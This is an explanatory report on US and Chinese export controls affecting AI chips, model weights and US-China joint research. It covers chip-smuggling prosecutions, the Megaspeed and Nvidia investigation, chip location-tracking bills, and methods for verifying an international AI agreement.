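Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), BIS considers each application to ship a chip from the United States to China on its merits if the chip's performance score is below 21,000 and its memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. For faster chips, BIS presumes it will refuse. The score is the number of operations the chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 15,832.

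| Nvidia chip | Score, about | Memory speed, gigabytes per second | Application to ship from the US to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumed refusal |

Chips qualify for case-by-case review only if an independent American laboratory tests them. The exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for their own chips, and it may ship China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to them. The Chinese buyer must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

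Under the rule, some Chinese companies may get a license to buy H200s for use in China, but BIS refuses by default if they want the same chips for a data center in another country.

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent chips abroad without a license. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The November rule on foreign data centers narrowed that position. According to Morrison Foerster, operators can't avoid the rule's threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several linked sites. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

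The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. BIS chose the five countries because of the risk that chips sent there would end up in China.

### Customers on the Entity List

The Entity List includes Huawei, SenseTime and Z.ai, and exporting even ordinary software to a listed company can require a license. Many other Chinese AI companies are not on the list.

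In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions on listed organizations to companies that are at least half owned by them, but it suspended the change that November as part of a trade truce. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027. Until then, an American lab may be free to work with an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company.

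In a matching concession, China extended its own suspension by two months from November 10, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Both governments bargain with these controls, so a trade deal could change whether a joint project is legal.

### Know-how, staff and published research

Sharing technology can count as an export even if the technology never leaves the country. If an engineer in California explains controlled chip-making technology to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen, US law treats the conversation as an export to China, known as a deemed export. The rule does not apply if the colleague is a US citizen or permanent resident.

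The deemed export rule covers only technology and source code that BIS controls, and general methods for training language models are not on its control list. A Chinese researcher at OpenAI can therefore usually discuss a reinforcement learning method with teammates without a license. In 2023 BIS also exempted deemed exports from its main rules on advanced AI chips.

Other rules require Americans to get a license before supporting advanced chip production in China or helping Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction programs, even when no American product is involved. In May 2025 BIS warned that training an AI model for these intelligence or weapons programs could break the rules. Helping a commercial lab train a chatbot normally would not break them.

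These controls exempt published information and fundamental research, which is scientific work whose results the researchers intend to publish and are free to share. A secret project doesn't qualify as fundamental research because its participants have agreed not to publish. Losing the exemption makes the work illegal only if another rule requires a license, for example because the partner is on the Entity List.

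### Model weights and joint companies

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a control on AI model weights. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), it covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A training run of that size would take about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips 100 days at 40% of their top speed.

Now that BIS has removed the control, an American lab can generally send unpublished weights to a Chinese company without a license, unless the company is on the Entity List or the lab knows the model will serve one of the forbidden military purposes. This is a large gap in the rules if the aim is to stop joint research.

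The Treasury Department's outbound investment rules are stricter and cover joint ventures as well as share purchases. An American company may not form a joint venture with a Chinese partner if it knows the venture will train a model using more than 10^25 operations. It must report the venture if the model will use more than 10^23 operations. Lower limits apply to some biological models, and the rules ban investment in models of any size intended for military use or mass surveillance.

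A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of weights the model uses for each piece of text, multiplied by the number of pieces in the training data. For DeepSeek's V3, that is:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

A joint company could therefore legally have trained a model like V3 as long as the American partner reported it. The ban would cover most frontier models today. But a research contract that involved no investment and created no new company would generally fall outside these rules.

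### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its own list of controlled exports. They involve large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing, according to the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026).

The draft would ban some exports outright, including the core methods behind large models trained on sensitive national data and behind AI agents that serve national defense, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would also ban exports of tools that write malicious software, while AI methods for finding security flaws would need a license, Xinhua reported.

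Under the draft, Chinese companies could still sell access to restricted models over the internet, but installing such a model on a computer abroad would count as an export because the technology itself would leave China. The draft exempts anything already public through papers or open-source releases.

The ministry also promised nearly automatic licenses for joint research that uses foreign resources. This suggests that Beijing wants to supervise joint research with foreigners more than it wants to stop it. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

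The public could comment on the draft until November 15. Since October 16, companies have had to register transfers of the listed technologies, including those already under way. They must name the recipient, its country and the intended use. A Chinese lab that licensed a listed method to an American partner would thus have to report it to Beijing or break the rules.

### Which joint projects would be legal?

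The table applies these rules to several kinds of joint work. A real case could depend on details such as who owns the partner and what the researchers exchange.

| Joint work | US rules | Chinese rules, including the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a training method together | Exempt | Exempt once public |
| Secretly sharing general training methods with an unlisted Chinese lab | Usually no license | Registration, and later perhaps a license, if China's side shares a listed method |
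| Doing the same with Z.ai | License, because Z.ai is on the Entity List | Same as above |
| Sending an American lab's weights to an unlisted Chinese lab | Usually no license | None on exports |
| Sending a Chinese lab's unpublished weights to the United States | None on exports | Registration or a license if the model contains listed technology |
| Shipping H200 chips to a partner in China | License, case by case | None on exports |
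| Forming a joint company to train a model with more than 10^25 operations | Banned | Depends on what the Chinese partner contributes |

Breaking US export rules is a crime only if it is done willfully. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties of up to about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, even on companies that made an honest mistake.

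Methods and weights, the most valuable things labs could exchange, are among the least regulated. If two labs had secretly traded them, export prosecutors might never have had a reason to investigate. A lack of prosecutions is therefore better evidence against projects that needed smuggled chips than against trades of methods or weights.

### Chip-smuggling prosecutions

In 2025 and 2026 the Justice Department brought a series of cases over Nvidia chips.

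| Defendants | Goods and value | Charges | Evidence described by prosecutors | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, California | H100s and other chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Exporting without a license | Shipping records, payments from China and Hong Kong, phone messages | Charged August 2025 |
| Alan Hsu and his company Hao Global, Texas | H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million | Smuggling and illegal exports | False shipping papers, more than $50 million that came from China | Pleaded guilty October 2025 |
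| Hon Ning Ho and three others, Florida | 400 A100s delivered; later shipments of H100s and H200s stopped; $3.9 million in payments | Conspiracy, smuggling, money laundering | Bank transfers, false customs documents | Charged November 2025 |
| Yih-Shyan Liaw, a founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two others, New York | Servers with Nvidia chips; about $2.5 billion sold to an intermediary | Conspiracy to break export law, smuggle goods and defraud the government | Sales records and messages | Charged March 2026; new indictment in December |

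The New York case is by far the largest. Prosecutors say a Southeast Asian company bought the $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. They did not charge Super Micro. On December 8, 2026, the department announced charges against three executives over the scheme, which it now links to the cloud company Megaspeed (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

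Agents arrested the owner of a California technology company and accused him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

Of the cases in the table, only the Texas one had already led to convictions when prosecutors announced it, so the others rest on allegations. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, compares four federal cases and finds a similar pattern of shell companies and false paperwork in each.

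The defendants had to buy real products, pay for them and get them across borders. Each step involved a bank, a supplier or a shipping company that kept its own records. A payment from China for goods supposedly bought by a Malaysian company is suspicious even if the shipping papers look perfect.

### Cadence and other companies

Well-known American companies have also supplied customers they should not have. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which makes software and hardware for designing chips, agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break export controls. The customer was China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university that builds supercomputers. The United States had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 over concerns about nuclear weapons research.

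According to the Justice Department, Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary sold design tools to the university at least 56 times between 2015 and 2021, using another name for the customer. In May 2015 the subsidiary's head of sales wrote that the subject was "too sensitive" and told colleagues not to use the university's name in English. Some Chinese staff hid the buyer's identity from Cadence's compliance department.

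Commerce Department settlements with two other companies involved larger sums.

| Company | Goods | Value | Period | Violation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Chip design tools for a military university | About $45 million | 2015–2021 | Conspiracy, a crime; civil export violations | Guilty plea; more than $140 million in net penalties |
| Applied Materials | Chip-making machines for SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer | About $126 million | 2021–2022 | Civil export violations | $252 million penalty, 2026 |
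| Seagate | 7.4 million hard drives for Huawei | About $1.1 billion | 2020–2021 | Civil export violations | $300 million penalty, 2023 |

The Cadence case looks most like covert cooperation. People at an American company's subsidiary agreed to help a Chinese institution and hid it for six years. But they were selling a finished product, and the public documents describe no joint design work. The case also shows that one part of a company can hide a relationship from another, so headquarters may sincerely deny a relationship that exists.

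Seagate, by contrast, hid very little. After the United States tightened its rules on Huawei in 2020, Seagate's two main competitors stopped selling to the company, but Seagate continued, arguing that the new rule did not cover its drives. A BIS penalty therefore shows that the agency thought a company had broken the rules, but it is not necessarily evidence of a secret relationship.

Physical evidence can expose diversion too. In 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese customer whose order had matched the chip. The think tank CSIS estimates that Huawei had obtained more than two million such chips by then.

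### How many chips were diverted?

There is no official total for Nvidia chips smuggled into China, and the best-known public estimates use different units and cover different periods. The last column of the table allows a comparison by assuming that each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server, and uses 1.4 kilowatts of power.

| Estimate | Basis | Period | Chips, about |
|---|---|---|---|
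| Center for a New American Security (CNAS): 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | Reports of smuggling and a judgment of how much went unreported | 2024 | 140,000 as a middle estimate |
| Financial Times: at least $1 billion worth | Contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade | Three months of 2025 | At least 25,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm: more than 1.5 gigawatts | The firm's own data | Not stated | More than one million |

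The third figure comes from AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary that does not explain the calculation. If the chips were newer models, which use more power, the same 1.5 gigawatts would supply perhaps 750,000.

The estimates could all be consistent. Smuggling 25,000 chips every three months would be 100,000 a year, close to the CNAS middle estimate, and the SemiAnalysis figure could include several years of smuggling. But the top of the CNAS range alone is more than ten times the bottom, so the total is highly uncertain.

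Nvidia has disputed the scale of the problem. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion and noted that the latest systems were large and heavy. The Texas guilty pleas came five months later. The company has also argued that building data centers from smuggled chips makes little sense, because it provides support and repairs only for authorized products. The lack of support would make smuggled chips less useful, but buyers still paid for them.

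The prosecutions probably account for only a fraction of the trade. The New York, Texas and $300 million cases total about $3 billion, or 74,000 chips at the assumed price. That is roughly half the CNAS middle estimate for 2024 alone, although the cases cover several years. The true share is probably lower, because prosecutors have not said that all $2.5 billion of servers in the New York case reached China.

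### What smuggling says about a hidden project

The smugglers and their customers agreed to trade and hid their deals, which meets two of the three tests for covert cooperation, but these cases don't meet the third, joint frontier research. The sellers wanted money, and nothing in the charges suggests that an American lab helped use the chips or shared in the resulting models.

The cases also help us estimate how much the lack of a known joint project means. Suppose smugglers moved 300,000 chips in the years the cases cover and prosecutors found 74,000 of them, about a quarter. If a joint project had the same chance of exposure, finding none would cut the odds that one exists by only a quarter. The comparison is rough because the 300,000 is an assumption and a joint project may not be as easy or as hard to detect as a smuggled chip.

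A joint project might be harder to detect than smuggling if the labs exchanged only code and weights, which need no customs form. The Cadence sales went on for six years, and the guilty plea came four years after they ended, so a project that began in 2024 could still be unknown to the public even if investigators already knew about it.

### Money for enforcement

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in 2025, which Congress raised to about $235 million for 2026. That budget has to cover licensing and policing exports worldwide of everything from software to aircraft parts. In 2025, BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, the region through which most of the accused smugglers sent their chips.

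Supporters of a larger budget point to the scale of the trade. The servers in the New York case alone were worth more than ten times BIS's annual budget. The penalties against Cadence, Applied Materials and Seagate total nearly $700 million, almost three years of funding, but BIS does not keep the penalties it collects.

More officers would help with tasks that nobody can do from Washington, such as counting a data center's servers in person. In November the Commerce Department also blacklisted seven Southeast Asian companies, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). Blacklisting takes few resources, but smugglers can set up a new company faster than officials can investigate the old one.

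The November rule on foreign data centers will add to BIS's enforcement work. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about BIS's capacity to enforce the rule and about the cost to companies that comply. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or canceled since the rule appeared, though some of that may be business the rule was meant to stop.

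In 2025, Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed rewarding people who report chip smuggling. Informants could reveal things an inspector would miss, including a research partnership that used smuggled chips. They would get no reward for reporting a partnership that broke no export rule.

### Bills to track chip locations

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make exporters equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location. Companies would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved or that someone had tampered with it.

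One method uses the time a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the answer sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = 200 kilometers × response time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometers away, so it can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore. A slow answer proves much less, since an ordinary network delay could explain it. The chip also needs a secret key to prove its identity, or another machine could answer for it.

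Supporters say such checks would let BIS focus its few inspectors on chips that don't respond. This approach might have exposed the alleged New York scheme within weeks.

Nvidia opposes mandatory controls built into its chips. In August 2025 it argued that a "kill switch" or secret access would give hackers a weakness to exploit and damage trust in American technology. This is a strong objection to a remote kill switch, which some policymakers had suggested, but a weaker one to a location check that cannot control the chip. Chipmakers also worry about cost and losing foreign customers. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chip.

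In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software that could estimate where a customer's chips were. This weakens the claim that location checks are impractical, but a smuggler would not choose to install the software. The main dispute is therefore whether the checks should be compulsory and how well they would resist tampering.

Location checks would do little to reveal joint research, because two labs could train a model together on chips that never left an approved data center.

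## What does the Megaspeed case establish about Nvidia and China?

Nvidia supplied Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US prosecutors are now investigating over possible chip diversion to China. The case has also produced sworn evidence that Nvidia made an unpublished promise to win Chinese approval for a takeover in 2020, and that it took part in drafting license terms for Chinese buyers. No court has found that Megaspeed diverted chips or that anyone connected with it spied for China.

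### From an export inquiry to sworn testimony

The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department that the Department of Justice (2026) posted on November 17. Singapore's police and customs began their own investigation in February 2025, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). They were investigating whether servers declared as going to Malaysia had been sent on elsewhere.

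On June 24, 2025, agents from BIS, the US export control bureau, carried out a check at Megaspeed in Singapore with its chief executive, Alice Huang, present. Singapore's police interviewed her the same day and took her passport. The visit is one of the best-documented events in the case because both governments had officers involved and both describe it.

In early November 2026, press reports said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), and that US officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. By his account, the relationship lasted from the second half of 2024 until late 2025 or early 2026, so it overlapped with both investigations and with Nvidia's decision to stop supplying her company.

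| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens its inquiry |
| February 2025 | Singapore starts a separate investigation |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed |
| June 24, 2025 | BIS makes its check in Singapore |
| August 30, 2025 | Alice Huang leaves Megaspeed, according to the company |
| October 2025 | The New York Times asks whether Megaspeed diverted restricted chips |
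| February 2026 | Singapore closes its case against Alice Huang with a warning |
| November 5, 2026 | Three House chairmen ask Jensen Huang for a briefing |
| November 11 | Jensen Huang resigns |
| November 17 | The US departments announce that Justice is leading a criminal investigation |
| November 23 | Jensen Huang returns to his job at President Trump's behest |
| December 1 and 2 | House committees interview Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter |
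| December 3 | Jensen Huang testifies to the Senate Banking Committee |
| December 7 | The House committees release Teter's transcript |
| December 8 | Prosecutors link Megaspeed to the New York server-smuggling case |

Congress at first relied on newspaper reports. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026) calls Alice Huang a "publicly reported Chinese intelligence asset." Twelve days later, in the committee's *Jensen Huang and NVIDIA Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026), the same three chairmen called her a "potential" one. A fourth chairman also cited recent reporting when he asked for briefings, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*. These letters show that the reports alarmed Congress, but they don't independently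 confirm what was reported.

### The spying allegation and the denials

News accounts differ on how sure US officials were that Alice Huang was a spy. ABC News' *Nvidia agreed to ‘non public’ conditions with China to get key technology* (2026) says US intelligence suspected her of spying. Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026) says officials had reportedly concluded that she worked for China's intelligence service. Neither names an official who said so.

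Beijing denies the allegation. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) reports that the Justice Department had not determined whether she was an intelligence officer. Megaspeed denied any wrongdoing, and *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (PBS News, 2026) reports that outside lawyers were leading the company's internal investigation.

Singapore concluded in February 2026 that it had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses over the server declarations. But police found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning. Singapore never investigated her for espionage, so its decision neither supports nor weakens that allegation. It is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

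In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate, Jensen Huang admitted having affairs and said they had brought turmoil to Nvidia. He denied giving Alice Huang any confidential information, and said he had not believed she was a spy or received a government warning about her.

He said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer that "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China." This denial concerns only what Nvidia believed, so it could be true even if Megaspeed had diverted thousands of chips. He also said he wanted to get to the bottom of the recent reports about Megaspeed.

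The table sorts the main assertions by the best support that is public.

| Assertion | Best public support | Dispute or denial |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang had a relationship with the head of a Nvidia customer | Admitted | None |
| US agents made a check at Megaspeed in June 2025 | Documented by two governments | None |
| Alice Huang gave Singapore's police inaccurate information | Documented as a police finding | No court has tested it |
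| Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sell list | Documented and testified | The date |
| Nvidia accepted an unpublished Chinese condition in 2020 | Testified | What it means |
| Nvidia gathered Chinese buyers' edits to US license terms | Testified | Whose interests it served |
| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | Reported from unnamed officials | Beijing denies it |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Press reports and a criminal investigation | Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
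| Jensen Huang gave her confidential information | None | He denies it |

### When did Nvidia stop selling to Megaspeed?

The US departments say Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025, but Teter testified that he ordered the block in October. According to Sharpe Research, which read the transcript, he was certain of October but unsure about anything earlier. Both accounts could be right if someone at Nvidia had imposed an earlier block that Teter did not know about or that had lapsed. Otherwise, Nvidia may have been free to supply Megaspeed for about four months after American agents made their check. Nvidia's orders and shipping records for those months would help settle the question.

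Witnesses also disagree about what led to the October block. Jensen Huang told senators that Megaspeed had refused to let Nvidia look at some boxes. Teter said that Nvidia's staff could not complete a check at a site in Malaysia because the Malaysian authorities were doing their own inspection and wanted the equipment left in place (Evans, 2026, *What Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*). Megaspeed may have had something to hide if it refused an inspection, but Nvidia learned much less about the company if the Malaysian authorities prevented one.

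Teter testified that he told Jensen Huang, his chief executive, about the block "right away." Huang first told the House that nobody had brought it to his attention, then that he had learned of it "at some point." At the Senate hearing, he said Teter had told him about it, but he had learned the reason for the block only after his House interview. The conversation was more than a year old, so one of them may have misremembered it. Both men also have an interest in how responsibility is divided.

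Teter said Nvidia had started verifying where its products ended up only in 2025, shortly before the New York Times story. He could not remember how many servers the company had failed to account for. He also agreed that no single person had been in charge of export compliance, although Jensen Huang had first told the House that Teter was. This admission is more credible because it reflects badly on Nvidia. It is evidence of weak controls, which can let diversion happen without anyone at the company agreeing to it.

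Nvidia says it has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. It has also developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling.

Reports also differ on why the US Commerce Department reportedly paused its inquiry. According to 吳's *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (2026), the New York Times and Bloomberg reported that the pause came after Teter contacted investigators in August 2025 and mentioned a senior Commerce official. Commerce officials said the senior official had neither interfered nor told investigators to share information with Nvidia. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause, in its title, to the Justice Department's request. The Commerce and Justice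 departments complained of inaccurate reporting in a joint statement, but they did not mention Teter's contact or a pause, so they did not refute either account.

Megaspeed was not on the Entity List on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). A listing requires much less proof than a conviction, so Megaspeed's absence from the list might suggest that officials have little evidence. Or they may have held off on listing it to protect the criminal investigation.

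### The "secret agreement" over Mellanox

For five days after Teter's interview, the public had only lawmakers' descriptions of what he said. Sharpe Research later checked 32 of the lawmakers' statements against the transcript. By its own grading, 12 were confirmed and 14 were right in part or in substance but not as worded. Three were not in the transcript, three could not be checked, and none was contradicted outright.

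The best-known of these descriptions concerns Mellanox, an Israeli company whose networking equipment lets thousands of chips work together. Nvidia needed China's approval for the $7 billion acquisition because Mellanox had sales in China. In a statement released after the interview, John Moolenaar said Nvidia had made "a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party not to onshore critical technology" (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

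The Associated Press's *Nvidia Agreed to ‘Non Public’ Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (2026) and ABC News quote Teter's answers, which support part of Moolenaar's description.

| Moolenaar's words | Teter's testimony and the public record |
|---|---|
| "secret" | The concession was redacted in documents. Teter called it "non-public, not confidential from you all" |
| "agreement" | Nvidia made the concession to win approval for the purchase |
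| "with the Chinese Communist Party" | Nvidia dealt with China's market regulator, a government agency in a state that the party controls |
| "not to onshore critical technology" | Nvidia agreed to keep Mellanox's engineering operations and staff in Israel, which Teter said it already planned to do |

In April 2020 the regulator imposed seven conditions and openly withheld two of them as confidential, according to *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026), a Reuters story. The five published conditions required Nvidia, among other things, to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms and to keep its products compatible with those of other manufacturers. The promise about Israel is probably one of the two withheld conditions, though Reuters could not confirm this.

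Teter said the regulator didn't want Nvidia to turn Mellanox's products into "U.S. technology" that Chinese customers could no longer get. Lawmakers have good reason to care about this, because it means Nvidia accepted a term that China wanted in order to protect its buyers from future American restrictions. The main American controls on advanced AI chips came two and a half years later, so the term was not designed to evade those particular rules.

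CBS News makes a stronger claim in *Inside Nvidia's "secret agreement" with Beijing, hidden from the U.S*. Citing Chinese corporate and government filings, it reports that the agreement helped state-controlled companies get around export controls and buy thousands of Nvidia's chips. To prove this, the filings would have to show that the companies bought the chips, that the sales needed a license, and that the companies could not have bought the chips without the agreement.

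Relations between Nvidia and the regulator later worsened, and in September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese antitrust law and the conditions of the Mellanox approval. Such a finding would be unusual if the two were secretly cooperating. The 2020 concession is best described as an undisclosed tie between a company and a foreign regulator. It covered where engineers would work and who could buy the products, and none of the testimony quoted in these accounts describes joint research.

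### Did Nvidia help Alibaba negotiate?

When they released the transcript, Moolenaar and Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast accused Nvidia of "helping Chinese companies like Alibaba negotiate the security conditions for H200 chips" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel*, 2026).

The accusation is largely accurate but omits that a senior Commerce official had asked Teter to help work out the license terms, according to testimony reported by Evans. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, wanted a single set of terms for all buyers. Teter sent a draft to prospective customers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and put their edits into a proposal for the US government. He then joined a call with US agencies about which conditions the buyers would accept.

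As the seller, Nvidia gained from weaker license conditions, though governments often consult companies about rules, and a condition that every buyer rejects would produce no sales. Representative Ro Khanna asked Teter about a reported Nvidia proposal to limit some customer screening to purchases of $1 billion or more. Teter could not recall the final threshold, but said more detailed checks on smaller users might have led cloud companies to reject the terms.

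Teter said Nvidia had shipped relatively few H200s to China before shipments stopped. He knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China on where the chips had gone, and could not recall whether the licenses required any. The arrangement therefore raises a question about how well the US government protected its own rules. It is a poor example of covert cooperation, because American officials took part in the negotiation, which was about the sale of finished chips.

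### If the worst allegations were true

Suppose that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence and got secrets from Jensen Huang, and that Megaspeed sent restricted chips to Chinese AI labs. If Nvidia knew nothing of this, it would be a victim of espionage and fraud. The theft of its secrets would not count as cooperation, because Nvidia would not have consented to it, just as Google did not consent to Linwei Ding's theft of its files.

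Jensen Huang took his own laptop and phone to China, according to Moolenaar, while Teter took loaned devices. Huang's devices could have given Chinese intelligence a way into Nvidia's files without the relationship or help from anyone at the company.

The case would look worse for Nvidia if its executives had known about the diversion and continued to supply Megaspeed. Moolenaar and Mast want to know whether Jensen Huang had the company act improperly for Megaspeed and Alice Huang. They point to Nvidia's contacts with the US government after she asked for information about Singapore's investigation. Teter, who learned of the affair only in November 2026, said he had tried to act in Nvidia's interests.

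Proof that Nvidia executives knew about the alleged smuggling would show that the company was a willing party to it, but not that it took part in joint research. Nvidia's reported engineering help to DeepSeek is closer to joint work than anything alleged about Megaspeed.

Investigators would have evidence of joint research if they found, for example, messages in which Nvidia's engineers planned a training run with the Chinese users of Megaspeed's servers and arranged to share the model. Nothing like this appears in the lawmakers' statements or the published accounts of Teter's testimony.

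## Could anyone prove that no secret cooperation is taking place?

Nobody can prove that American and Chinese labs are not secretly working together, because no search could cover every lab, computer and conversation. But if a search would probably have found a secret project and finds nothing, such a project becomes less likely. Researchers have proposed many ways to check whether countries are complying with an AI agreement. These methods could rule out some large hidden training runs, but most would not reveal that two labs were sharing a run that one of them had declared.

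### What an empty search proves

No one could prove that American and Chinese labs are not secretly cooperating, because the claim covers every pair of labs, every period and every kind of joint work. A single authenticated case would disprove it, but however many searches found nothing, cooperation could still exist somewhere no one had looked.

Suppose there are 1,000 suspected projects, each with a 10% chance of being real, so about 100 are real. A search that catches 80% of real projects and raises no false alarms would find about 80. About 20 of the remaining 920 would be real, so each would still have about a 2% chance of being real.

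If p is the starting probability and d is the chance that the search would find a real project, the general rule is:

probability after finding nothing = p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

| Chance that the search would find a real project | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 9.5% | 0.95% |
| 50% | 33% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 17% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

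A second, independent search with the same 80% chance of finding each project would leave about 4 of those 20 undetected and cut the probability to 0.4%. But if satellites missed all 20 because the projects were underground, a second satellite would miss them too.

The 80% figure is an assumption, and investigators could easily overrate their own searches. A team could measure d by hiding mock projects and counting how many the investigators find.

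*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a violator will look for the check least likely to catch them. If inspectors would find 95% of secret data centers but only 20% of false reports about known ones, a careful violator would use a known data center and lie about it, and the chance of detection would be 20%.

### Methods for checking an AI treaty

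A study by Baker and colleagues, led by the research organization RAND, describes six approaches that could each, in principle, verify an agreement independently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how soon various methods could be ready. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose permission they need and gives a way to evade each.

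The table combines the three papers. Its readiness estimates are optimistic because Scher and Thiergart assume governments would be as determined as the United States was after the September 11 attacks.

| Method | What it could detect | Whose consent it needs | Readiness | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images | Large data centers | Nobody's | Under a year | Underground sites, hidden cooling |
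| Energy monitoring | Unexplained heavy power use | Nobody's if spies obtain the data; otherwise the grid operator's | Usable for large sites | Small sites, or a data center inside a power plant |
| Customs and financial records | Large purchases of chips and equipment | Nobody's | In use for other goods | Domestic chips, shell companies |
| Chip accounting | Chips missing from their declared sites | Chip owners and their governments | Under a year for a basic register | Older or smuggled chips that nobody registered |
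| Data center inspections | Undeclared or altered chips | The host government | Counting could start at once | Hidden equipment, falsified logs |
| Chip factory inspections | Undeclared production | The host government | Under a year | A factory that inspectors don't know about |
| Security features in chips | The code and data that a chip used | Chip owners and manufacturers | Years away | Hackers, untrustworthy manufacturers |
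| Network taps | Data traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Data center owners | Needs development | Encryption, a partial view of the traffic |
| Power and heat sensors | More computing than the owner declared | Data center owners | Needs development | Small jobs fall within the margin of error |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions and slips | Employers and the host government | Ready | Staff agree on a convincing lie |
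| Whistleblower programs | Anything the staff know | Nobody's, but they work better with the host government's help | Ready | A small, loyal team |
| Intelligence services | Private messages, documents and plans | Nobody's | In use | Good counterintelligence |

The papers disagree about how useful satellites would be. Wasil and colleagues consider heat images especially promising, because chips give off heat that is difficult to mask. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites could distinguish an AI data center from any other kind. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, but note that hiding a data center is risky. For example, a country building one underwater might have to hire one of the few companies with experience, whose staff could reveal the project.

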